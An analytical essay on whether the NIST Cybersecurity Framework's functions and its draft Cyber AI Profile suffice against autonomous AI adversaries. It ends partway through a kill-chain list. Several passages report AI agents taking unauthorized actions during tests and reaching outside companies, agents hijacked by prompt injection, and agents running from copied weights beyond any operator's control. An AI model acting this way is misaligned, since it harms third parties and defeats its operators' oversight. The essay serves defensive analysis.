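# The NIST Cybersecurity Framework as a taxonomy of defensive posture, and its fit to autonomous AI adversaries

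## The six functions and three ways of defending

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is a voluntary guide to managing cyber risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published version 1.0 in 2014, version 1.1 in 2018 and the current version, 2.0, in February 2024. The framework is best known for its six functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover), which organizations can use to sort what they do, or plan to do, about attacks on their computers and data. Many governments and other organizations use the framework, in the United States and abroad.

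NIST wrote the CSF for any organization and any technology, so it had no particular attacker in mind. Version 2.0 does mention AI, but as something an organization uses and whose risks it has to manage. Since then, AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps with little human supervision, have started entering systems without authorization, some directed by an attacker and some without anyone telling them to. Whether the six functions still describe an adequate defense depends partly on what counts as defense. It can mean striking at the attacker, denying it what it needs or absorbing the harm, and it is not clear that the functions cover all three.

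### Outcomes, not actions

NIST (2024) calls the central part of the framework the Core and describes it as "a taxonomy of high-level cybersecurity outcomes". Each Function is divided into Categories, and each Category into Subcategories that each state one outcome. For example, the Function Respond includes the Category Incident Mitigation, which includes the Subcategory RS.MI-01, "Incidents are contained". NIST gives no totals, but the appendix lists 22 Categories and 106 Subcategories.

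| Function | NIST's definition | Subcategories | One of them, in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | "The organization's cybersecurity risk management strategy, expectations, and policy are established, communicated, and monitored" | 31 | GV.RM-02: the organization states how much risk it will accept and keeps the statement current |
| Identify | "The organization's current cybersecurity risks are understood" | 21 | ID.AM-02: it keeps an inventory of the software, services and systems it manages |
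| Protect | "Safeguards to manage the organization's cybersecurity risks are used" | 22 | PR.DS-11: it makes, protects, maintains and tests backups of its data |
| Detect | "Possible cybersecurity attacks and compromises are found and analyzed" | 11 | DE.CM-01: it monitors its networks for events that may do harm |
| Respond | "Actions regarding a detected cybersecurity incident are taken" | 13 | RS.MI-01: it contains incidents |
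| Recover | "Assets and operations affected by a cybersecurity incident are restored" | 8 | RC.RP-03: it checks that backups are intact before restoring from them |

All six definitions describe outcomes without specifying who or what achieves them. NIST warns that the Core's outcomes are "not a checklist of actions to perform", because the actions vary between organizations, as does the person responsible for them. A hospital has contained an incident whether a technician pulled a cable or software isolated the infected machine with nobody watching.

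The CSF lists outcomes, and guidance on how to achieve them is in online supplements that NIST updates more often than the framework itself. Implementation Examples suggest concrete steps. Informative References map each outcome to other standards, such as SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Quick-Start Guides introduce particular topics. Because the CSF doesn't prescribe actions, a fair objection to it has to be that it omits a worthwhile outcome, not that it omits a particular action. NIST can partly answer even that objection, since it describes the Subcategories as not exhaustive.

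NIST advises working on all six functions at once, though a list that ends with Recover can also be misread as a timeline. According to NIST, neither the order nor the size of a group indicates sequence or importance, so the 31 Subcategories under Govern do not outweigh the 8 under Recover. NIST draws the functions as a wheel with Govern at the hub, because Govern informs how an organization carries out the other five. Govern, Identify, Protect and Detect go on continuously, while Respond and Recover are kept ready and start when an incident occurs.

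Although an organization can build its security program without following the functions in sequence, some sequence does apply within a single incident. Respond covers only detected incidents, so an intrusion that nobody notices gets no response. One Subcategory of Respond (RS.MA-05) has the organization apply its criteria for starting recovery, and the first Subcategory of Recover (RC.RP-01) begins once the response process initiates it. A fast attacker would shorten the time available for these steps.

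### Profiles and Tiers

NIST generally calls the Core a "taxonomy" and uses "posture" when discussing the Organizational Profile, which describes an organization's "current and/or target cybersecurity posture" in terms of the Core's outcomes. The CSF is thus only indirectly a taxonomy of defensive posture, because it classifies outcomes, and a posture is the mix of outcomes that a defender achieves or aims for. Two hospitals can work from the same 106 Subcategories and end up with very different postures if one spends most of its money on keeping intruders out and the other assumes that intruders will get in and pays for backups.

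A Current Profile lists the outcomes that the organization achieves or attempts, and says how far it achieves them. A Target Profile lists the ones it has selected and ranked. NIST suggests five steps for using them:

1. Decide what the Profile is to cover.
2. Gather the policies, risk records and business impact analyses that bear on it.
3. Fill it in.
4. Compare Current with Target and write a plan for closing the gaps.
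5. Carry out the plan and update the Profile.

A Profile can be narrow in scope; one of NIST's examples deals only with ransomware and the financial systems it might hit. An organization can show its Current Profile to a prospective customer, or give its Target Profile to a supplier to explain what it expects. Community Profiles are baselines that many organizations share for a sector, a technology or a type of threat. One of these is the draft Cyber AI Profile, which NIST issued in December 2025 to apply the CSF to AI.

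Tiers describe how rigorously an organization governs and manages its cyber risk. At Tier 1 (Partial), the organization deals with risks case by case and may have no process for sharing security information internally. At Tier 2 (Risk Informed), management has approved certain practices but may not have made them policy for the whole organization. At Tier 3 (Repeatable), the organization has formal policies, which staff apply consistently and review. At Tier 4 (Adaptive), it adjusts its practices based on past incidents and predictive indicators, uses real-time or near real-time information to act on supplier risk, and responds to sophisticated threats in a "timely and effective manner", though NIST doesn't specify how fast a response must be to count as timely.

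NIST encourages organizations to move to a higher Tier when risks or legal mandates are greater, or when a cost-benefit analysis supports it, rather than wanting everyone at Tier 4. A Tier is at best indirect evidence about results because it describes practices, and an organization could follow every Tier 3 procedure and still lose its data.

### From Know and Prevent to Govern

The framework began with Executive Order 13636, which President Obama signed on 12 February 2013. It directed NIST to lead work on a voluntary framework for critical infrastructure, drawing on existing standards and the private sector. NIST's *DRAFT Outline* (2013), dated 1 July, had five functions: Know, Prevent, Detect, Respond and Recover. It also had three Implementation Levels, which later became the Tiers. NIST asked reviewers to help fill gaps in its material, including the scarcity of helpful metrics for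 how effective an organization's cybersecurity is.

The names Know and Prevent lasted little more than three weeks. Participants at a workshop in San Diego that July generally supported the five functions but suggested refinements, and NIST's *Update on the Development of the Cybersecurity Framework* (2013), dated 24 July, announced that the two would become Identify and Protect. "Prevent" implies that an attack will fail, while "Protect" allows for one that partly succeeds, and version 2.0 describes Protect as lowering both the likelihood and the impact of adverse events. At the time, however, NIST gave stakeholder input as its only reason for the change.

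Many participants at the same workshop also complained that the order of the functions implied that organizations should carry them out one after another. The warning in version 2.0 therefore addresses an objection that dates from when the functions were introduced.

NIST adopted the outcome-based wording later. In the August 2013 discussion draft, as reproduced in WilmerHale's *NIST Issues Discussion Draft of Preliminary Cybersecurity Framework*, Detect, Respond and Recover each began with an instruction to "develop and implement the appropriate activities". The boundaries between functions also changed. Early NIST slides placed response planning under Prevent, while version 2.0 places incident response plans under Identify (ID.IM-04). It would therefore be a mistake to rely heavily on which function an outcome falls under.

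The five functions already had their current names in October 2013, when *NIST Releases Preliminary Cybersecurity Framework* (Malykhina, 2013) reported on the preliminary version. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 kept all five. Both were titled "Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity". NIST dropped that title in 2024, when it released a version for organizations of every kind.

Version 2.0 added Govern, much of which is older material moved from other Functions. According to NIST's list of withdrawn elements, Business Environment, Governance, Risk Management Strategy and Supply Chain Risk Management all moved there from Identify. A few individual items came from elsewhere, such as the one on cybersecurity in human resources, which was in Protect. The four Identify Categories had 17 Subcategories in version 1.1, while Govern has 31, and the number on supply chains alone rose from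 five to ten. The Oversight Category, under which an organization reviews how its strategy is performing and adjusts it, looks new, since nothing in the old Identify, Protect, Detect or Respond maps to it. Govern mostly clarifies who is responsible for cyber risk and how far along the supply chain they have to look.

### Interdiction, chokepoint denial and consequence absorption

NIST's functions sort outcomes by their place in managing risk. Another way to sort defenses is by what they do to the attacker or to the harm. Suppose a criminal gang gets into a hospital's network, encrypts the patient records and demands payment in cryptocurrency for the key.

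*Interdiction* means acting outside the defender's own systems to stop or disrupt the attacker or its infrastructure. The hospital would not ordinarily do this itself, but the police might arrest members of the gang or seize the server the gang uses to control its malware.

*Chokepoint denial* means withholding something the attacker needs, such as computing power, money, identity or access, at a point the attacker must pass through. A cryptocurrency exchange could freeze the ransom before the gang converts it into cash. Earlier, the hospital could have required a second proof of identity for remote logins, so that a stolen password would not have been enough. The hospital controls its login page but not the exchange, and this difference matters because an organization applies the framework to itself.

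*Consequence absorption* means keeping essential services running at a tolerable level while an attack partly succeeds. In a hospital, nurses switch to paper charts, surgeons postpone routine operations, and the emergency department stays open. Absorption is easily confused with restoring records from backups, but it makes the disruption bearable rather than ending it. A hospital with flawless backups but no paper procedure might still have to turn ambulances away for two days while technicians restore the records.

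Interdiction and denial are easy to confuse because both can leave an attacker without a server. The simplest way to distinguish them is by whether the attacker already has the resource. Seizing a server that a gang is using is interdiction, while refusing to rent the gang a server, as a hosting company might, is denial.

The CSF's outcomes are broad enough to fit almost anything, so deciding whether it covers any of these ways of defending requires a test. Under a strict test, a Subcategory covers a way of defending only if achieving its outcome is itself an act of that kind. PR.AA-03, under which an organization authenticates users, services and hardware, covers chokepoint denial because authentication withholds access from anyone who cannot prove an identity. ID.RA-02, under which an organization receives threat intelligence from information-sharing forums, does not cover interdiction.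 The intelligence may eventually lead the police to the gang's server, but receiving it is not an action against anyone.

RS.MI-01, the containment of incidents, is harder to classify. The police could well contain the hospital's incident by seizing the gang's server in time, but the hospital could also contain it by pulling a cable. Because the hospital can fully achieve the outcome without anyone acting against the attacker, containment is not in itself interdiction, and the Subcategory fails the test.

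The strict test counts only what the CSF names, so it understates what a capable organization can accomplish with the framework. NIST leaves the means open on purpose, and GV.RM-04, the outcome on strategic direction for "appropriate risk response options", could include all three ways of defending if an organization's leaders wanted it to. A defender of the CSF could therefore object that the test penalizes a list of outcomes for not being a list of actions. That objection has some merit, but under a looser test GV.RM-04 alone would cover anything an organization might choose to do, and coverage would no longer distinguish one framework from another.

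### Three kinds of AI adversary

An autonomous AI adversary is an AI agent that carries out harmful or unauthorized actions without a person directing each step. The defender's options depend on who, if anyone, intended the harm, which this definition leaves open.

Sometimes a human attacker picks the target and the agent does the work. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) reports a 2026 warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that threat actors use AI to automate each stage of an intrusion. An advisory that August described AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers in industrial plants. Neither warning shows that the AI acted autonomously. A script written by a model is still a tool, and a person may have run it by hand.

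Hijacked agents belong with these. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that someone else's agent will read, and the agent then follows them. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that US agencies class the resulting actions as instructed, even though the agent's owner never wanted them.

In other cases, nobody told the agent to do harm, but it departed from the instructions of its operator, the organization that runs it and can restrict it or shut it down. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named significant episodes of this sort "control incidents". TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between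 July and October 2026, all of agents taking unauthorized actions during training or evaluation. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. The columnist's own tally is over 80, but this figure calls for some caution because it comes from a security vendor and the column does not list the cases.

Some of those accounts are hard to classify as instructed or uninstructed. In Anthropic's incidents, according to the same column, the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet. An agent that attacks a real company in the belief that it is a practice target has arguably followed its instructions in the wrong place. The victim's losses are the same either way, but better-run tests would prevent this kind of attack, whereas preventing uninstructed attacks would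 take better-behaved agents.

The most speculative of the three possibilities is an agent that no operator can stop. It might run from a copy of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) on machines whose owners do not know it is there. The October 2026 practices single out the copying of weights and unmonitored inference (running a model where nobody is watching) as two channels of particular concern. These are precautions, not reports of actual incidents.

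The hospital example shows why it helps to distinguish them. If a gang directs the agent that encrypted the records, the police can still arrest the gang and an exchange can freeze the ransom. If the agent belongs to an AI company and has strayed from a test, there may be no ransom to freeze and nobody to arrest, and the hospital's best move could be to call the company, which can shut the agent down. If the agent has no operator, there is no one to call, and the remaining option is to take away the computing power and access it depends on. Paper charts work in every case, because nurses can use them without knowing who or what encrypted the records.

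### "Super intelligence" in US government documents

US documents from the autumn of 2026 onward often use "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones used "AI". President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026, telling executive departments and agencies to use the new term in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Section 3(a) gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, according to the full text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The official term therefore doesn't mean a system that far exceeds human abilities, as "superintelligence" usually does elsewhere.

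That meaning is broad enough that a spam filter plausibly qualifies. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives that humans define. This governing definition sets no threshold of capability, although the order's opening section refers to a new era and the White House, in a fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, presents the name as conveying "the true capabilities" of current technology.

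Two companion bills in Congress use nearly the same words in the stronger sense. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced them that September to ban artificial superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the ban as covering AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity. Neither bill has become law.

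The law firm note *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) points out that the order changes no statute and places no obligation on private parties. The order also does not require agencies to alter historical documents, so CSF 2.0 still says "artificial intelligence". NIST has posted a notice that it is updating its communications, and its website now calls the Cyber AI Profile the Cyber SI Profile. The October 2026 practices use the terms "SI agents" and "SI control incidents". The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact. Unless Congress does so, "SI" in a US government document means AI of any strength.

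## The view that the functions suffice and need only tailoring to AI

NIST's publications suggest responding to AI attackers by keeping the CSF's outcomes as they are and telling organizations which ones AI makes more pressing and what to watch for in pursuing them. On this view, a hospital worried about AI agents needs someone to go through the existing 106 Subcategories with AI in mind, not a seventh function. NIST has started that review.

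### Why NIST keeps the outcomes

CSF 2.0 describes its outcomes as technology-neutral. It lists cloud, mobile and AI systems among the environments they apply to, and NIST intends them to cover later technologies too. The claim is plausible because the outcomes state what to achieve rather than how to achieve it. A hospital, for example, wants to contain an incident whether the intruder is a person or a program.

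Neutrality is also practical, because a defender often doesn't know whether its attacker is a human or an AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) advises organizations to sort internal network traffic by whether people, conventional programs or AI tools produced it, but concedes that traffic from outside is hard to sort this way. If the CSF had separate categories for human and AI attackers, the hospital might not know which to use in the first hours of an attack.

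NIST wrote this draft Profile with MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, after a concept paper, a public workshop and three working sessions in 2025. The Profile assumes that an organization already has a security program and adds to it. It leaves AI undefined in the hope of staying useful as the field changes. Its examples of AI systems range from search engines and scheduling software to large language models and agents.

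The Profile ranks outcomes and comments on them, while another NIST project, the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), is meant to provide detailed safeguards. An overlay adapts the controls in SP 800-53 to a particular situation. Megas and colleagues list overlays in development for generative AI, predictive AI, and AI agents working alone or together. These are for organizations that use or develop AI, so they could help an AI company keep its agent within set limits but would do little to protect a hospital that the agent had already reached.

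### Secure, Defend and Thwart

The draft Profile divides its advice into three focus areas, each with a one-word name.

*Secure* is about the AI systems that an organization runs or builds. Megas and colleagues give the examples of a restaurant that uses AI to forecast demand, an insurer that uses it to set premiums and a power grid that uses it to balance its load. Such organizations have to protect the models, their training data and the suppliers of both.

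*Defend* covers defenders' use of AI. AI can sift through alerts, suggest what to do during an attack and work out which systems to restore first. Some security teams are experimenting with groups of agents that look for attacks, respond to them and check one another's work.

*Thwart* is about attackers who use AI. According to the draft, their attacks differ from others in speed and scale, in how easily an attacker can launch them, and in being "dynamic and optimized". Its first examples are fake messages, voices and videos that deceive staff, and malware that AI has written to evade existing detection tools. The last example is closest to an autonomous adversary. It involves agents that carry out successive phases of an intrusion, from mapping the target to collecting its data. For this example, the draft cites a 2025 report by the AI company Anthropic on an espionage campaign that AI had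 orchestrated.

The draft uses the same rows for all three focus areas, one for each of the 106 Subcategories. Each row has a column of general remarks and a column for each focus area, which gives a proposed priority, considerations and references to other guidance. A hospital can therefore look up a single outcome, such as keeping logs, and see what it involves for the hospital's own AI, for AI that helps its security team and for AI used by attackers.

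### What the priorities mean

Priority 1 (High) marks the Subcategories that NIST considers most critical to a focus area, which an organization should typically address first. Priority 2 (Moderate) comes next. Priority 3 (Foundational) may be less urgent, though NIST says it does not mean low priority. Megas and colleagues call the ranking "a subjective exercise" based on observation and expert judgment, and they expect organizations to adjust it. A hospital with ventilators on its network could reasonably raise containment from Priority 2 to Priority 1.

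Three rows show how the tailoring works in practice.

| Subcategory | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR.PS-04: the organization generates log records and makes them available for monitoring | Priority 1. Log settings that other software lacks, such as a model's detection thresholds | Priority 1. Use AI to scan logs for anomalies, have people confirm the findings, and consider protecting the logs from tampering | Priority 1. Monitor and log continuously, because fast, large-scale attacks may strain detection and show new patterns |
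| RS.AN-03: it establishes what happened in an incident and the root cause | Priority 1. Complex attacks on AI may call for new expertise, tools and methods | Priority 1. Examine model logs, records of what the model was asked and produced, and data on where its components came from | Priority 1. Search explicitly for signs that the attacker used AI, and follow threat intelligence to learn what those signs are |
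| RS.MI-01: it contains incidents | Priority 2. Standard practices apply. Containment matters more because AI can move faster than people, but the methods are the same | Priority 3. Be ready to disable a compromised agent's autonomy and privileges quickly. AI can also recommend containment steps | Priority 2. Block or isolate systems so that an attack that adapts to avoid detection cannot spread |

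No cell in the Thwart column uses the word "autonomous", although the introduction to that focus area does. The containment row comes closest, describing an attack that adapts as it proceeds. That row also contains the plainest statement of the tailoring view. According to its Secure column, AI can outpace people, which makes containment more important, but "the methods of containing these incidents remain the same." Isolating an infected machine works against an agent as it does against a person, provided that someone or an automated system does it in time.

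The row on root causes is less satisfactory because it presupposes an adversary. The hospital's investigators, following it, would find out whether the attacker used AI. If an AI company's agent had strayed from a test, they would also need to know that nobody had sent it, because the hospital's next step would then be to call the company.

Where NIST has identified no considerations unique to AI, the draft uses the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply," sometimes adding a reason for the priority or a referral to the Defend column. The phrase appears under Thwart for 73 of the 106 Subcategories (once misprinted as "patches"), including 8 of the 24 with priority 1. For example, NIST gives identities and credentials (PR.AA-01) priority 1 because AI lowers the barrier for attackers, but the practice itself does not change. If NIST is right, an organization that already follows the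 CSF well has done most of its preparation for AI attackers.

### Which functions rank highest

The draft gives no totals, but anyone can count the top priorities in its tables.

| Function | Subcategories | Priority 1 under Secure | Priority 1 under Defend | Priority 1 under Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 31 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Identify | 21 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Protect | 22 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Detect | 11 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
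| Respond | 13 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Recover | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 106 | 23 | 28 | 24 |

Under Thwart, Protect has both the most top-priority Subcategories (nine) and the highest share of its own Subcategories rated top priority (41 percent). The nine cover credentials, access permissions, general training, specialist training, software maintenance, hardware maintenance, logging, blocking unauthorized software, and protecting networks from unauthorized access. A security manager would have recognized all of them ten years ago. Identify is next at 29 percent. All six of its top priorities are in the Risk Assessment Category, where Megas and colleagues argue that organizations need to find and fix vulnerabilities faster because AI helps attackers find and exploit them.

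Under Respond, the draft gives top priority to sorting incidents by type and urgency, finding the root cause, and keeping a sound record of the investigation. These steps help an organization understand an incident but don't stop it. Containment has priority 2 and eradication priority 3, which is a strange order for responding to an attacker whose distinguishing feature is speed. However, the draft also suggests automatic blocking and isolation under RS.MA-04, the outcome on escalating incidents.

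Recover has no top priority under the Thwart focus area, even though NIST describes Thwart as "building resilience". Backups have priority 3, and the mechanisms that keep systems resilient in adverse situations (PR.IR-03) have priority 2. NIST may think that restoring a system is much the same job whoever damaged it. That would be reasonable for the restoration itself, but less so for how often the hospital has to restore its systems.

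These numbers support only tentative conclusions. Changing a single score would raise Respond from 23 percent to 31 percent. The evidence behind the scores is also uneven. For 11 of the 13 Respond Subcategories and 7 of the 8 under Recover, the Thwart column has only a note that AI-specific references are pending, compared with 1 of the 21 under Identify. The low ranking of Respond and Recover could therefore reflect how little material NIST had in December 2025 as much as any finding that they matter less.

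### Incident response on the same six functions

Organizing a real incident from start to finish is a stronger test of the functions. NIST has tried this in SP 800-61 Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi et al., 2025), which rebuilds its incident response guide as a Community Profile of CSF 2.0.

When the previous revision came out in 2012, incidents were relatively rare and narrow in scope, and an organization usually finished dealing with one in a day or two. NIST could reasonably treat response as a cycle run by a separate team, which held a formal review after each incident and used it to prepare for the next. By 2025, according to Nelson and colleagues, incidents were frequent and far more damaging, and recovery often took weeks or months. Waiting for a closing review could leave an organization exposed to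 the same weakness again in the meantime, so the new guide has organizations share lessons as soon as they identify them.

The new model has three levels. The bottom level is preparation, which consists of Govern, Identify and Protect. These functions prevent some incidents and reduce the harm from others, but they are broader than incident response and not part of it. The top level is the response itself, which consists of Detect, Respond and Recover. The middle level is continuous improvement, a Category of Identify (ID.IM) which feeds lessons from any function back into the others. Suppose the hospital has inventoried its systems (Identify) and divided its network into sections (Protect). When it notices an intruder (Detect), it can isolate the right section (Respond) and restore the machines there (Recover). It can also use what it learns to improve the inventory before the incident is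 over.

Nelson and colleagues also give the best practical reason for writing guidance at the level of outcomes. The details of incident response change so often, and vary so much between organizations, that NIST no longer considers it feasible to keep them in one static document. It has moved them to online resources that it can update without publishing a new edition. Attackers who use AI would presumably make the details change even faster, which favors NIST's approach as long as someone keeps the online resources up to date.

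The guide's definition of an incident is broad enough to include those caused by AI agents. It comes from a 2014 federal law and covers any occurrence that jeopardizes information or systems "without lawful authority", as well as violations of security or acceptable-use policies, and it does not mention an attacker. An agent that wandered into the hospital's records during a test would cause an incident just as a gang would, and so might an agent that broke the rules of the company running it. But all seven of the guide's example incidents begin with an attacker's action, such as flooding a service with requests or compromising a vendor's software, so a reader would not learn from them what to do about an uninstructed agent. NIST now plans to revise the guide again.

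### Support from outside NIST

Others have also found the functions convenient for sorting defenses. The security executive Sounil Yu devised the Cyber Defense Matrix, a grid with the functions as columns and kinds of asset, such as devices, networks and data, as rows. A security team writes its tools and practices into the cells and looks for the empty ones. The AI Defense Matrix likewise uses the functions as columns.

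This kind of reuse shows that practitioners find the categories helpful, which is a merit in a taxonomy, but it cannot show that the categories are complete. If the functions omit a way of defending, a grid with the functions as columns will omit it too, and the gap will not appear as an empty cell.

*Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks*, published by Shaun Ee and colleagues in August 2024, compares three approaches more directly. A functional approach starts from the kinds of activity that risk management should include, as the CSF does. A lifecycle approach assigns safety and security work to the stages of developing a model. A threat-based approach starts from what attackers do, as ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of tactics and techniques, does. Ee and colleagues advised AI developers and policymakers to begin with the functional approach and build up the other two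 for later use.

Their main reason was that guides to the functional approach already existed. That is a good reason to start with the functions, though a weak one for using nothing else, which they did not suggest. They were also writing about the risks of developing advanced AI, two years before the 2026 disclosures of agents entering other companies' systems. Their advice is little help in judging whether a hospital could rely on the functions against an agent.

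The draft Profile has since borrowed from the threat-based approach. Some of its Thwart cells refer to measures in ATT&CK and in ATLAS, MITRE's counterpart for attacks on AI systems. Readers can thus start from an outcome and find particular techniques, but to learn which outcomes would stop a given technique, they have to search the tables for it.

### The January 2026 workshop

NIST discussed the draft Profile with people from government, industry and academia in January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the main themes: governance, the Profile's stability over time, how attackers can reach AI systems, consistent terms for AI, more specific guidance on particular risks, and opportunities to use AI in defense.

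Stability is probably the most difficult of these for the tailoring view. Under the draft, organizations should update their AI policies more often than other policies and frequently reconsider how much AI risk they will tolerate. The draft's priorities could become outdated just as quickly. NIST can reply that the framework has layers so that a Profile can change while the Core stays the same. But an organization that wants to know what is different about AI then depends on the Profile, which goes out of date fastest.

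The request for consistent terms is also understandable. The draft doesn't define AI, and NIST has left the glossary for a later version. The draft's tables refer to "AI-enabled" attacks and "AI-initiated" incidents without distinguishing the two. An attack by a gang's agent could be either. An incident caused by an agent that strayed from a test is AI-initiated but not AI-enabled, because there was no attacker. The wording doesn't help a hospital decide whether the Thwart column applies to that case.

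The workshop's ideas for more specific guidance included use cases. The six tables alone fill 72 pages. A small clinic is unlikely to read them all and might get more from a use case about an organization like itself.

None of these themes involves adding functions or adopting a different framework, which is mild evidence in NIST's favor. The evidence would be stronger if the participants had been more representative, but people who doubt that a Profile is the right tool have less reason to spend a day improving one.

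### Where AI is unlike ordinary software

The phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" implies that AI can be treated as ordinary software for many purposes. Much of the evidence against that idea comes from the draft Profile itself. Megas and colleagues write that AI tends to behave less predictably than other systems, and in ways that are more opaque and more dependent on context. Some weaknesses are inherent in a model or its training data, so an organization may find one and be unable to remove it.

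When a hospital restores ordinary software from a backup, it goes back to a version from before the intrusion and checks that nobody has altered it. With an AI model, the flaw that the attacker exploited may be present in every earlier version. The backup would then pass an integrity check but be as vulnerable as the model it replaced. In the hardest cases, according to the draft, recovery may mean retraining the model completely.

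Monitoring has a similar problem. Some defensive systems keep learning from daily network activity, and an intruder could gradually teach such a system to treat a suspicious pattern as a false alarm. The hospital's detector would still work by every usual measure, but it would no longer report that pattern. Changes are also hard to manage, because even a small change to an AI system can bring risks that nobody can foresee, and the only way to discover them may be to make the change and test the result.

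These differences would weaken NIST's position more if they affected the outcomes, but in the examples above only the methods fail. The hospital still wants its restored systems to work safely and its monitoring to find intruders, and the CSF has a Subcategory for each. NIST never claimed that one method would work for every technology. But the examples make it harder to accept "standard practices apply" in rows where the draft gives no reason for it.

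Most of them also concern AI that belongs to the defender. When the AI belongs to someone else, the hospital can't use even the remedies the draft suggests. It can't examine the model's logs or revoke its privileges, because the company or gang that runs the model controls both.

Better methods may not fix one difference. The focus areas treat AI as something an organization protects, something it defends itself with, or something an attacker uses. An agent that departs from its instructions and breaks into a hospital starts as the first and ends up resembling the third, except that no attacker is using it. An AI company could find part of an answer in scattered rows of the draft, which have it assign a person responsibility for what an AI system does (GV.RR-02), watch its own systems for anomalous activity (DE.CM-09), and decide in advance when to disable an AI system's autonomy (ID.RA-06).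 The hospital would have only the Thwart column, which assumes an adversary. NIST and two other US agencies addressed such agents separately in their practices of October 2026.

NIST has not yet published a version of the Profile that takes account of this. It held more working sessions in April and May 2026 on the Profile's elements, technical content and usability. In November 2026, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project page under its new name, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and had no draft later than the one from December 2025. When Megas and colleagues announced that draft, they said the next version would be final, but according to the draft itself, an initial public draft is expected first and significant changes are possible. For now, NIST's most detailed advice on AI attackers predates the AI companies' 2026 accounts of unauthorized actions by their agents.

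## The view that the functions omit action against the attacker and its supplies

On this view, the functions make an organization harder to attack but do nothing to weaken the attacker. A hospital could achieve every outcome in the CSF, and the gang that attacked it would still have its servers, money and members. The gang could then attack the hospital again or move on to another one. Tailoring the CSF would not fill the gap, because a Profile uses the outcomes already in the Core.

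A version of this complaint predates the framework. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) argued that ordinary network defenses deal with the defender's weaknesses and neglect the adversary. They worked at the defense contractor Lockheed Martin and were concerned with well-funded groups that pursue a target for years. They rejected the assumptions in standard incident response that response starts after an intruder has got in and that the intruder used a fixable flaw, citing a 2008 NIST publication as one example. Neither assumption suits an attacker that keeps coming back with new methods.

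### The Subcategories closest to interdiction

A Subcategory passes the strict test for interdiction only if its outcome is itself an action against the attacker. Five Subcategories come close enough to be worth checking.

| Subcategory | What the hospital does | What happens to the gang |
|---|---|---|
| RS.MI-01: incidents are contained | Isolates the infected machines | It cannot spread further in the hospital but keeps its own servers |
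| RS.MI-02: incidents are eradicated | Removes the malware and cancels the stolen passwords | It has to break in again |
| RS.CO-02: stakeholders are notified of incidents | Tells patients, regulators and perhaps the police | Nothing, unless someone who was told acts |
| RS.CO-03: information is shared with designated stakeholders | Passes on details of the attack, such as the addresses of the gang's servers | Nothing, unless a recipient acts |
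| ID.RA-02: threat intelligence is received | Learns what other victims have seen | Nothing, though its next attempt may be harder |

"Eradicated", the most aggressive-sounding term, refers to the incident, which the hospital can eradicate without the gang losing anything it had before it broke in. NIST describes the Category that includes containment and eradication as activities "to prevent expansion of an event and mitigate its effects", and those effects are on the hospital.

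The line between the hospital's systems and the attacker's is less clear when the attacker is an AI agent that no operator can stop, because the agent might be running on the hospital's own server. Removing it would deprive it of a machine, whereas removing a gang's malware leaves the gang with all its members. If the server held the only copy, eradication would destroy the adversary, but the hospital would have no way of knowing this, and any other copies would keep running. Eradication is still not interdiction, because the hospital acts only on its own machine. It is closer to chokepoint denial, since the agent loses computing power.

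Notification and sharing help someone else to act, but how much they help depends on whom the organization tells. Their Category covers coordination with stakeholders "as required by laws, regulations, or policies", so a hospital with no duty or policy to tell the police could achieve both outcomes without the police hearing about the attack. Two other Subcategories, RS.AN-06 and RS.AN-07, have investigators preserve the integrity and origin of their records and data. A prosecutor would need that evidence, but an organization can achieve these outcomes even if nobody prosecutes the attacker.

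None of the 106 Subcategories passes the test for interdiction. Several would make the police's work easier, and if every hospital in a country achieved them, the police would probably catch more gangs. The framework thus supports interdiction by others but does not include it among the outcomes an organization should achieve.

### The Lockheed Martin matrix

Other ways of classifying defenses have words for action against an attacker. Hutchins and colleagues began by dividing an intrusion into seven phases, which they called a kill chain:

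1. Reconnaissance: the intruder chooses and researches a target.
2. Weaponization: it packages malicious code in something deliverable, such as a document.
3. Delivery: it sends the package.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, through a flaw in the software or a mistake by a user.
5. Installation: the intruder installs a lasting way back in.
6. Command and control: the infected machine connects to a server from which the intruder can direct it.
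7. Actions on objectives: the intruder steals data, damages systems or moves on to other machines.

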